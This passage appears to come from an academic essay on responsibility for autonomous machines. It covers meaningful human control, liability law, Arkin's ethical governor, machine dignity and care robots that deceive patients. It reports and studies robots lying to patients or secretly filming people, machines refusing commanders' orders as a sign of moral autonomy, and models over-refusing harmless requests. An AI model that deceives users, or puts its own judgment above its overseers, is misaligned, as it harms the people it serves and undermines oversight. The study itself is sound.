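Santoni de Sio's later work develops the theory mainly for traffic. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) explains tracking as a match between a system's behaviour and its controllers' intentions and moral reasons, whereas engineers usually study causal control. His work with Mecacci also separates immediate reasons, such as the intention to brake now, from more distant plans, which allows a company's strategy to count as a form of control.

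Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that reasons do not always favour a single action. Suppose a car can either wait behind a cyclist or overtake lawfully, and neither choice is better overall. The car tracks the reasons either way, but the person who answers for it cannot say why it overtook rather than waited. That seems harmless on an empty road, but it matters more when a program recommends one of two equally good applicants for a job and the other asks why she was not chosen.

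In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, a group of government experts had until 2026 to agree by consensus on elements of an international instrument. The group's mandate left open whether that instrument would be legally binding.

### The human in the loop

Matthias had argued in 2004 that supervision is often impossible, and in his 2012 interview with Reisener and Lehr he was even more sceptical about supervising weapons. He called the human in the loop, the person who must approve a machine's attack, a diversion meant to persuade the public that the weapons are not really autonomous. He described a robot that detects the flash of an enemy's gun and fires back at that spot. Such a robot is useful only if it fires within the same tenth of a second, because the enemy will have moved by the time a person has considered whether shooting is right. Even when a person is present, he said, the situation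 gives them no interest in contradicting the machine.

Later research on human control supports him. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* describes operators who receive too little information, have too little time and tend to accept whatever the system proposes. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) adds that an operator who rubber-stamps decisions can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures that the wider organisation caused. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault for looking at her phone, but Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly.

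Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven largely agree with Matthias here. They say that a person can be in the loop without having control, for instance if her task is to press a button by reflex when a light goes on. The operator of the muzzle-flash robot would not satisfy the tracing condition, so someone else would have to, such as the officer who decides where the robot may operate. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* gives a similar example in which people control a drone swarm's mission, operating boundaries and morally important classifications, but not every movement.

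This answers the objection about speed, since an officer planning a mission has more than a tenth of a second. The objection about motive is harder to answer. An officer who wants to win, or a company that wants to launch its product first, may have as little interest in contradicting the machine as the operator does. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recognise this and call for a culture of responsibility like the safety culture in aviation. The tracing condition correctly identifies the missing motivation, but people still have to create it, which will be difficult for an army at war.

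Tracing also requires someone to understand a system's possible effects, and Matthias denied that anyone could foresee a learning machine's effects in detail. But the officer may need to know only that the machine is unpredictable and roughly how badly it could go wrong. She would then be responsible for taking the risk, which is also the critics' answer to Matthias's elevator case. If she cannot know even that much, the tracing condition is not met. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci concede that systems able to reprogram themselves may be incompatible with meaningful human control.

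The two conditions therefore show people which machines to redesign, restrict or leave unused, but do not make anyone responsible for a machine that fails them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explicitly accepts this shift of purpose. It treats the problem as a "control-gap", to be solved by building systems whose risk is morally acceptable rather than by finding someone to blame.

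### A machine that pays for its own damage

Matthias's own solution is to change the law and leave the machine uncontrolled. His book *Automaten als Träger von Rechten* is, according to its subtitle, a plea for a change in the law. He told Reisener and Lehr that if society does not want to treat the damage like that of an earthquake, the only way out may be to make the machine responsible.

For civil law, which deals with compensation, Matthias thinks a machine has to meet only modest requirements. It must act without supervision and make its own decisions, which even a chess computer does within the game. The law could then treat a self-driving car as liable and have it take out insurance. Part of the value the car produces would go to the insurer, which would pay for the damage. He stresses that this is a legal fiction and does not imply that the car is a person. The law already contains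 many fictions. For example, a company can owe damages that neither its director nor its employees have to pay.

The fiction makes little difference while insurance covers the damage, because the value the machine produces would otherwise go to its owner. Suppose a delivery robot earns €30,000 a year and its insurance costs €700. The owner is left with €29,300 whether the robot or the owner is legally the insured party. The fiction matters more when the damage exceeds the coverage. If the robot causes €3 million of damage and its policy covers €1 million, a victim could pursue a liable owner for the rest, but if only the robot is liable, the victim gets nothing more unless the robot has other assets. Matthias's comparison with companies suggests that he would protect the owner in this way, but he does not discuss the case.

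Criminal law is different because it involves moral guilt. Matthias told Reisener and Lehr that he had come to believe people would not meet machines capable of guilt in the near future, because guilt demands too much of a machine. In his view, preventing a repeat of the offence, which is one aim of punishment, is easier with machines, because a programmer can reliably remove a particular fault, while five years in prison may not improve a criminal.

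That last claim conflicts with his 2004 account of neural networks. A programmer who cannot look up what a network has learned cannot guarantee that retraining has removed a fault in every situation. She could add a fixed rule that blocks the harmful action, but only if she can describe the action precisely enough.

Matthias rejects consciousness as a legal test because nobody knows what it is or can observe it in others. People rely on signs such as speech, but Apple's Siri could already talk in 2012, and some conscious people cannot speak. He thinks consciousness is too uncertain a basis for legal rules, which have to be usable in practice. His argument is convincing for civil liability, since a company can be sued without proof that it is conscious. It would be less convincing for rights meant to protect a machine from suffering, or for the kind of punishment Sparrow has in mind.

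### Lawyers for and against a new legal person

Christiane Wendehorst, a professor of civil law at the University of Vienna, rejects the electronic person in Forschung & Lehre's *Ist der Roboter haftbar?* (2020). She argues that treating machines like people in even a few respects would encourage ethically dubious confusion. The machine would also need its own assets, and a new type of company would then be the more obvious choice. Strict liability and compulsory insurance would produce the desired results more easily. Under German law, the keeper of a car already pays for the damage it causes regardless of fault, so Matthias's self-driving car leaves no gap in compensation. The remaining question is whether it is fair for keepers to pay the premiums if manufacturers cause most of the accidents.

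Outside traffic the law is less complete. Wendehorst considers a bank that checks its customers' credit. If an employee makes a wrongful mistake, the bank is liable even if it chose and supervised him carefully. But if the bank uses software from a reputable supplier and follows the manual, the prevailing view is that it is not liable. Matthias's operator is in almost exactly this position. Wendehorst would extend the rule for employees to highly autonomous machines.

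Wendehorst finds a harder problem in laws that refer to bad intentions. A person who exploits someone's desperate situation to charge an extortionate price commits usury. A pricing program might learn that people in such situations will pay more, without anyone at the company knowing. Insurance cannot solve this problem, because a court first has to decide whether anything wrongful has happened. She thinks legislators may have to write new rules.

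Gunther Teubner, a legal scholar in Frankfurt, thinks problems like these justify giving software partial legal status. In *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, Teubner (2019) would grant it to a program that has to choose between alternatives by weighing several criteria, and whose behaviour the programmer can neither predict nor explain afterwards. The program would not need to be conscious or even able to learn. It could make contracts on its user's behalf and count legally as the user's assistant.

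Teubner argues that ordinary strict liability does not suit software agents because it was designed for lawful but hazardous activities, such as running a dangerous installation. It also often excludes purely financial losses. The danger of a software agent is that it will make a wrong decision, so the law has to be able to judge the decision itself. If the decision was unlawful, the operator should pay, even if the operator did nothing wrong. Matthias would have the machine pay for its mistakes out of its earnings, whereas Teubner treats it as a legal actor in order to make someone else liable for them.

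Auer (2019) replies in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* that legal status for machines is neither necessary nor suitable. Product liability, for example, applies to a manufacturer whatever its legal form. The threat of damages is also supposed to make people behave better, but threatening a program makes no sense when a programmer could forbid the unwanted action directly. She adds that most accidental losses go uncompensated, usually as a deliberate policy.

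Auer's point about incentives is stronger against Matthias than against Teubner, because under Teubner's proposal operators can respond to the threat of having to pay. Matthias could still reply that insurers would charge more for dangerous machines, which would give buyers a reason to avoid them. But direct liability for the operator would have the same effect. Auer's remark about uncompensated losses shows that a gap in compensation need not be unjust, but not which losses the victims of learning machines should have to bear.

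Forster and Rieder (2021), in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte*, defend a special status for robots with only the rights and duties that legal dealings with them require. They think full legal capacity would go too far, since it would raise the question of whether robots may marry or inherit. They show that the idea has precedents. Ancient Greeks put animals and objects on trial, and landowners in Asia Minor once successfully sued a river for flooding their fields, with the fine paid from the ferry tolls. Insurance would cover damages against Matthias's car in much the same way, and neither the river nor the car would learn from a verdict.

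### The electronic person and product liability in the EU

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, as one option, making the most sophisticated robots electronic persons in the long run. Forster and Rieder describe the resolution as a call for the Commission to grant this status, but its wording was more cautious. The Commission never proposed it. An expert group advising the Commission found it unnecessary in 2019, and in October 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems do not need legal personality. The Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to help people harmed by AI sue those at fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

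The EU instead extended the liability of manufacturers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product. A manufacturer is liable, even without fault, if its product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after its sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

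This removes much of the excuse Matthias gave the elevator manufacturer, namely that the machine had changed since delivery. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that a defect arose only after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software or updates still under its control. Courts may also presume a defect when technical complexity makes it too hard for the victim to prove one.

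Some legal gaps remain. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so the executive stranded on the 34th floor could not use it to recover the cost of his missed meeting. The victim must also show, with or without the help of a presumption, that the product was defective. A cancer program might not count as defective if it raises no more false alarms than people are entitled to expect. A manufacturer can also argue that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the country has excluded this defence.

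Strict liability leaves the moral gap largely unaffected. Courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence, which may give victims part of the explanation that moral accountability requires, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to prevent harm. But because this liability does not depend on fault, a company can lose a case without anyone being to blame. The parents of the child whom Matthias's robot dog knocked down could win damages from Sony even if nobody could have known that the dog would learn to gallop.

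## War robots, deceptive care robots and the dignity of machines

Liability law mostly deals with harm that a machine has already done. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to prevent such harm with an ethical governor, a software component that blocks a military robot from using lethal force when that would break coded rules based on the laws of war. Matthias thought the idea misleading and dangerous, partly because a robot with such a component still has no conscience.

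### How the ethical governor works

In 2009, Arkin and two colleagues described a prototype of the governor, funded by the US Army. The governor sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the part that would carry it out. It receives the proposed attack, mission details such as where the robot may fire, and intelligence from outside sources. The robot's sensors also supply a classification of each possible target, for instance as a combatant, and the certainty of that classification.

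The governor compares this information with coded constraints, which either forbid an attack (prohibitions) or require one (obligations). Constraints from the laws of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires special two-key permission. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement, the instructions a military writes for a particular conflict or mission.

The governor withholds lethal force if the target's identification is not certain enough, if any prohibition applies, or if no obligation applies. If an attack passes these checks, the governor searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that will destroy the target with the least harm to bystanders. It still blocks the attack if that harm is too great relative to the target's military importance.

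In one simulation, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its firing zone. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocks the attack. In another, an enemy convoy stands between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor finds a release position for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and it permits the attack. People must decide beforehand how many such deaths a target is worth. In the prototype's hypothetical settings, the most important targets justify even high collateral damage.

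Arkin's reason for building the governor is that human soldiers also break the laws of war. Reisener and Lehr put this case to Matthias, citing US Army reports that soldiers do not always act ethically, partly because of stress and partly because their own moral ideas differ from international law. Matthias replied that every shop has some shoplifters, yet nobody proposes to let only machines do the shopping. The comparison is weak because shoplifters take goods, while soldiers who break the laws of war may kill civilians. If robots followed those laws better than soldiers do, that would be a serious reason to use them. But Arkin's team assumes that a robot will be able to tell combatants from civilians in the confusion of battle, and admits that this is a major assumption.

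### A governor its owner may not want

Arkin named his "ethical governor" after James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine from running too fast. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), Matthias argues that the comparison is misleading. The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work because he bears the loss if the engine runs out of control. An army wants to win, and Matthias told Reisener and Lehr that an impartial morality would sometimes favour the enemy. The army therefore has a motive to program an interpretation of morality that favours its own side. Matthias concludes that this conflict of interest makes effective control impossible in Arkin's design.

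The design partly supports his claim. Each constraint can be set to active or inactive so that operators can override it, and the governor ignores the inactive ones. But "impossible" is too strong. It would be fairer to say that the governor will be about as strict as the institution that runs it. Armies also have reasons to want restraint, such as discipline, the opinion of allies and the fear of prosecution, and the two-key rule makes it harder for one person to remove a law of war.

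Matthias also objects that Watt's governor corrects deviations from a set speed, whereas morality has no comparable "reference ethical action". This objection applies better to the name "ethical governor" than to Arkin's software, which works more like a checklist. Matthias's point that Arkin confuses laws, rules of engagement and moral rules is more damaging, since an attack can follow all of an army's written rules and still be wrong.

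Matthias takes his example of bad rules from the rules of engagement for the Kosovo conflict, which Arkin quotes in a book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack. Another makes an enemy aircraft a legitimate target if it is flying in the enemy's own airspace, which, as Matthias reads it, would include civilian airliners. He concludes that such rules cannot serve as binding instructions. Arkin's prototype could handle this contradiction, because a single prohibition outweighs any number of obligations. If the robot recognised the airliner as civilian, it would not fire. The example still shows that someone has to interpret the rules before coding them. A programmer who read the aircraft rule as an exception to the protection of civilians would produce a robot that could fire on the airliner.

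Nobody outside the military could check which interpretation the programmer chose. Matthias complains that a secret circle of officials writes the rules and that a few developers paid by the military turn them into secret code. He wants independent people to build the moral component and the public to be able to read it, and he says that even the enemy has an interest in seeing it.

His last objection is that robots do not refuse immoral orders. Some Germans saved lives by refusing orders under the Third Reich, and some soldiers in the Arab Spring refused to shoot at their fellow citizens. Matthias thinks both episodes would have been far worse with robots that obeyed every command.

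Arkin's best reply is that a working governor does refuse orders. It blocks an attack on a hospital no matter who orders it, cannot be swayed by the threat of a court-martial, and reports which constraint it applied. Outsiders could inspect and test its code, which they cannot do with a soldier's conscience, and governments could change the policy of keeping that code secret. Matthias accepts that a machine might behave better in war than a human if enough conditions held, but he thinks that in reality they do not.

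This reply works for crimes that soldiers commit against their orders, but not for crimes that a government orders, because the same government decides which constraints the robot has. A soldier's refusal is then one of the few protections left. It is unreliable, since many soldiers have obeyed criminal orders. Matthias does not estimate how often soldiers refuse.

He therefore called for an international ban on building and using such robots, like the one on certain landmines, with the United Nations monitoring compliance. He doubted that an order from the American president would help, because dictators and terrorists would want the weapons too. Although he had expected society to adapt to learning machines in general, he now agreed with Sparrow that armies should do without these weapons.

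### Refusal as evidence of moral autonomy

Matthias (2020), in *Dignity and Dissent in Humans and Non‑humans*, returned to refusal and asked whether a machine could have something like human dignity. In 2012 he had suspected that the idea of a moral machine was misconceived. Following the philosopher Martin Heidegger, he told Reisener and Lehr that a tool works only within purposes that people have given it, so a laser printer without toner, paper or a computer is just a large, odd stone. People can set their own purposes. In 2020 he said that a machine as autonomous as a human would qualify for dignity on the same grounds, and he described what that would require.

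He starts from Immanuel Kant's claim that everything has either a price or a dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, as when a manufacturer recalls a car and supplies another, while something with dignity has no equivalent. Kant grounds human dignity in moral autonomy, the capacity to give oneself moral principles and act on them.

It is hard to see this capacity in someone who always does as she is told. A remote-controlled robot might follow the moral law perfectly because its controller does. Matthias compares the problem to a car rolling straight down a hill. The driver cannot tell whether the steering works until she turns the wheel, because the car might have gone straight anyway. In the same way, an agent shows that it governs itself when it refuses to do what others prescribe, provided the refusal comes from its own reasoning and values rather than from damage.

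A self-driving car that brakes when its owner would have driven on is not morally autonomous. The car and the owner may have different information, and would agree if they had the same. Matthias contrasts this with two soldiers who look at the same person across a battlefield. Both classify him as an enemy combatant, judge his intentions alike and follow the same rules of engagement. They may still disagree about whether to shoot, because they differ about fairness, religion or the justice of the war. A war robot would be morally autonomous only if it could disagree with its commander in this way and refuse, even if it never did.

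Matthias gives four conditions for a robot's autonomy:

1. The part of the robot that makes the moral decision must be identifiable, and must be an individual rather than one of many identical modules.
2. The robot must have had a real choice, which it made using values that it formed and adopted itself.
3. The decision must not come from a remote central computer. If it does, only that computer could be autonomous.
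4. The decision must not be divided among several processing units, because none of them would then be solely responsible for it.

The ban on divided decisions seems too strict, because a human brain also has many parts and nobody looks for the one that is solely responsible. Matthias takes up a strict reading of Kant on which the agent must also behave morally, since even a lie destroys the liar's dignity. Hardly any human would pass that test, so applying it to machines would be unreasonable.

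Language models already refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon, and give moral reasons. By Matthias's standard this is weak evidence of autonomy, because the developer usually trained the model to refuse them. A refusal would be stronger evidence if the developer had wanted the model to comply and the developer and model agreed on all the facts.

Even then the evidence would be ambiguous. Matthias claims that dissent shows moral autonomy unambiguously, but a car may also swerve because it has hit a stone. A model might refuse a harmless request because its training made it avoid certain words. Researchers could test for this by rewording the request, or by changing the facts that the model gives as its reason, and seeing whether the refusal disappears. If the refusal depended on those facts rather than on the wording, the model would at least be responding to moral considerations.

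It is harder to say whether the values were the model's own. Matthias denies moral autonomy to a car whose choices follow from what it learned in training, yet he accepts that a person can be free even though causes such as genes and upbringing determine all her decisions. He does not explain how training differs from upbringing, and his argument needs that explanation. Perhaps the difference is that a person can reject what her parents taught her and live differently from then on. A model with fixed weights can criticise its trained values in a conversation, but it cannot change them permanently. On this view its refusals would not count as dissent, though those of a machine that revised its own values over time might.

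### Identical copies

Matthias sees another obstacle in mass production. If a manufacturer sold thousands of copies of a sentient, morally autonomous robot, a buyer could replace one with another and notice no difference. Each robot would therefore seem to have a price, and for Kant nothing has both a price and a dignity. Matthias adds that connected cars share what they learn, which makes each Tesla practically a clone of the others.

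This argument seems to reverse Kant's reasoning. As Matthias himself says, Kant bases dignity on autonomy, not uniqueness. If a person is irreplaceable because she is autonomous, a second autonomous being just like her is another person whom nobody may sell. If dignity depended on uniqueness, a manufacturer could take away a robot's dignity by switching on a duplicate. The same would apply to a human being who was copied, and few people would accept that the original could then be sold.

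Copies also stop being identical once they have different experiences. Matthias's discussion of animals gives this some support, since he thinks a pet sheep with a name and a history is irreplaceable, unlike a nameless sheep in a herd of a thousand. But the pet's history matters because some human cares about it, and a being's dignity should not depend on whether anyone is fond of it.

Copying makes it harder to say what has dignity. If a thousand robots run the same program, share all their memories and never diverge, it is unclear whether destroying one of them destroys anyone. This difficulty about counting individuals would arise only if there were an autonomous individual to count. Matthias regards dignity as sufficient but not necessary for some human-like rights, so his earlier proposal to make machines liable for damage does not depend on the answer.

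### When a care robot may lie

People, especially the very young and the very old, often credit a robot with a mind it does not have. Matthias (2015), in *Robot lies in health care*, asks when a manufacturer may let a robot mislead users about its abilities, or even actively deceive them. His answer depends on how the deception affects trust and the user's autonomy. Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, summarise his four criteria: a robot's lie should be in the patient's best interests, increase her autonomy, lead to no harm and be transparent. Matthias thinks deception that meets his criteria is permissible and sometimes even morally called for.

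*To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, by Cruz, Chen and colleagues, describes a case that tests all four. A robot teaches an older patient to sort her own pills, a common exercise for people with Parkinson's disease. She finds it frustrating and may give up. Suppose she puts 17 of 20 pills in the right compartments, and the robot tells her she is doing perfectly.

The praise is in her interest if it keeps her practising a skill she needs. It may also increase her autonomy, since she will depend less on a nurse once she can sort the pills herself. Until then it reduces her autonomy a little, because she cannot sensibly decide whether to ask for help without knowing how well she is doing. The harm is easier to judge, since three misplaced pills could be dangerous if she trusts the robot and takes them. The lie is therefore acceptable only if she practises with dummy pills or a nurse checks the result.

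Transparency is the hardest criterion to meet, because a lie is unlikely to work if the robot announces it. The patient could agree beforehand that the robot will sometimes exaggerate her progress, and keep the right to ask for her true score. She would then know about the practice without knowing which compliments were false. The encouragement might still help, because people can respond emotionally to a robot even when they know it is a machine. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* calls this effect partial deception. Telling only the nurse or the family would provide some oversight, but the patient would still not know about the deception.

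The evidence suggests that openness might spoil the effect. Cruz and colleagues cite a rehabilitation system that got patients to try harder and recover better by showing them less effort than they were making, but those patients did not know about the deception. In most of the studies they cite, people who discovered a robot's deception trusted it less. Agreeing to the deception in advance might prevent this, except with a patient who has dementia and forgets that she agreed.

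### Harm, betrayal and public opinion

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that deception doesn't require an intent to deceive, and they judge it by its likely effects on individuals and society. Some people with dementia believe that a doll is a real baby and give up their bed for it, though its makers designed it as a children's toy. Such illusions can be harmless or even helpful. They become wrong when, for example, relatives visit less often because the robot seems to provide enough company, or when a school puts a robot in charge of children it cannot understand. Sharkey and Sharkey would require manufacturers to prove that robots for vulnerable people are safe, as drug companies must do for medicines.

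Matthias is stricter than Sharkey and Sharkey about some harmless illusions. If a robot seal comforts a woman who believes it is alive, and nobody neglects her as a result, they have little reason to object, but Matthias does because the deception is not transparent to her. They agree with him about responsibility. Matthias holds that when a robot says "I love you", its makers can foresee the deception even if they do not intend it. Sharkey and Sharkey conclude that makers who should have foreseen a harmful deception bear part of the responsibility. The maker of an affectionate robot cannot claim, as the elevator manufacturer in Matthias's example could, that nobody could predict the failure, so there is no responsibility gap.

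Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, would usually not call the declaration of love a deception. He distinguishes between lies about the outside world (external state deception), signals that suggest an ability or feeling the robot lacks (superficial state deception), and signals that conceal an ability it has (hidden state deception). He argues that because nobody can look into another mind, consistent behaviour is the best evidence of feeling anyone has, so a robot that consistently acts as if it cares should be believed. He considers concealment worse, because a companion robot that secretly records its owner betrays a relationship it was built to encourage.

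The weak point is that designers can train a robot to behave affectionately because affection sells, so even consistent affection is poor evidence of feeling. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi report in *Deception in HRI and its Implications* that the political theorist Henrik Sætra objects that people infer a robot's hidden states from its surface, so both kinds of deception can be betrayals.

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, tested Danaher's categories on 498 people, each of whom read one of three stories:

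| Kind of deception | What the robot does | Approval (−100 to 100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Called it deceptive | Named no deceiver besides the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External state | Tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's, that her dead husband will be home soon | 22.7 | 62.4 | 55% | 79% |
| Superficial state | Complains to a co-worker about getting sore while they carry a couch | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% | 75% |
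| Hidden state | Secretly films a guest while cleaning a holiday home | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% | 20% |

The results support Danaher's view that concealment is the worst of the three kinds, but not his view that displays of feeling are usually innocent. The study used only one story for each kind, so the differences may come as much from the stories as from the categories. For example, most people would object to secret filming in a holiday home even if the owner had hidden a camera instead of using a robot.

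Participants on average approved of the lie to Maria, mostly because it spared her pain. The lie probably fails two of Matthias's criteria, since it does nothing for her autonomy and she cannot know about it. His rules would forbid a practice that many human carers consider kind. That may be a reason to relax the autonomy requirement for patients who have lost most of their ability to decide for themselves.

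Esposito and colleagues reviewed 16 experiments in which robots actually deceived people and found mixed effects, ranging from a loss of trust to better engagement and performance. They also argue that, strictly speaking, a robot cannot deceive anyone and is only an instrument of deception, so the humans who develop it are solely responsible. Many of the people in the survey saw it differently. When the robot filmed a guest, most of them accused the house's owner or manager of deception as well, but when it lied to Maria, only about a fifth named anyone besides the robot, although somebody has usually designed such a robot to comfort patients with falsehoods.
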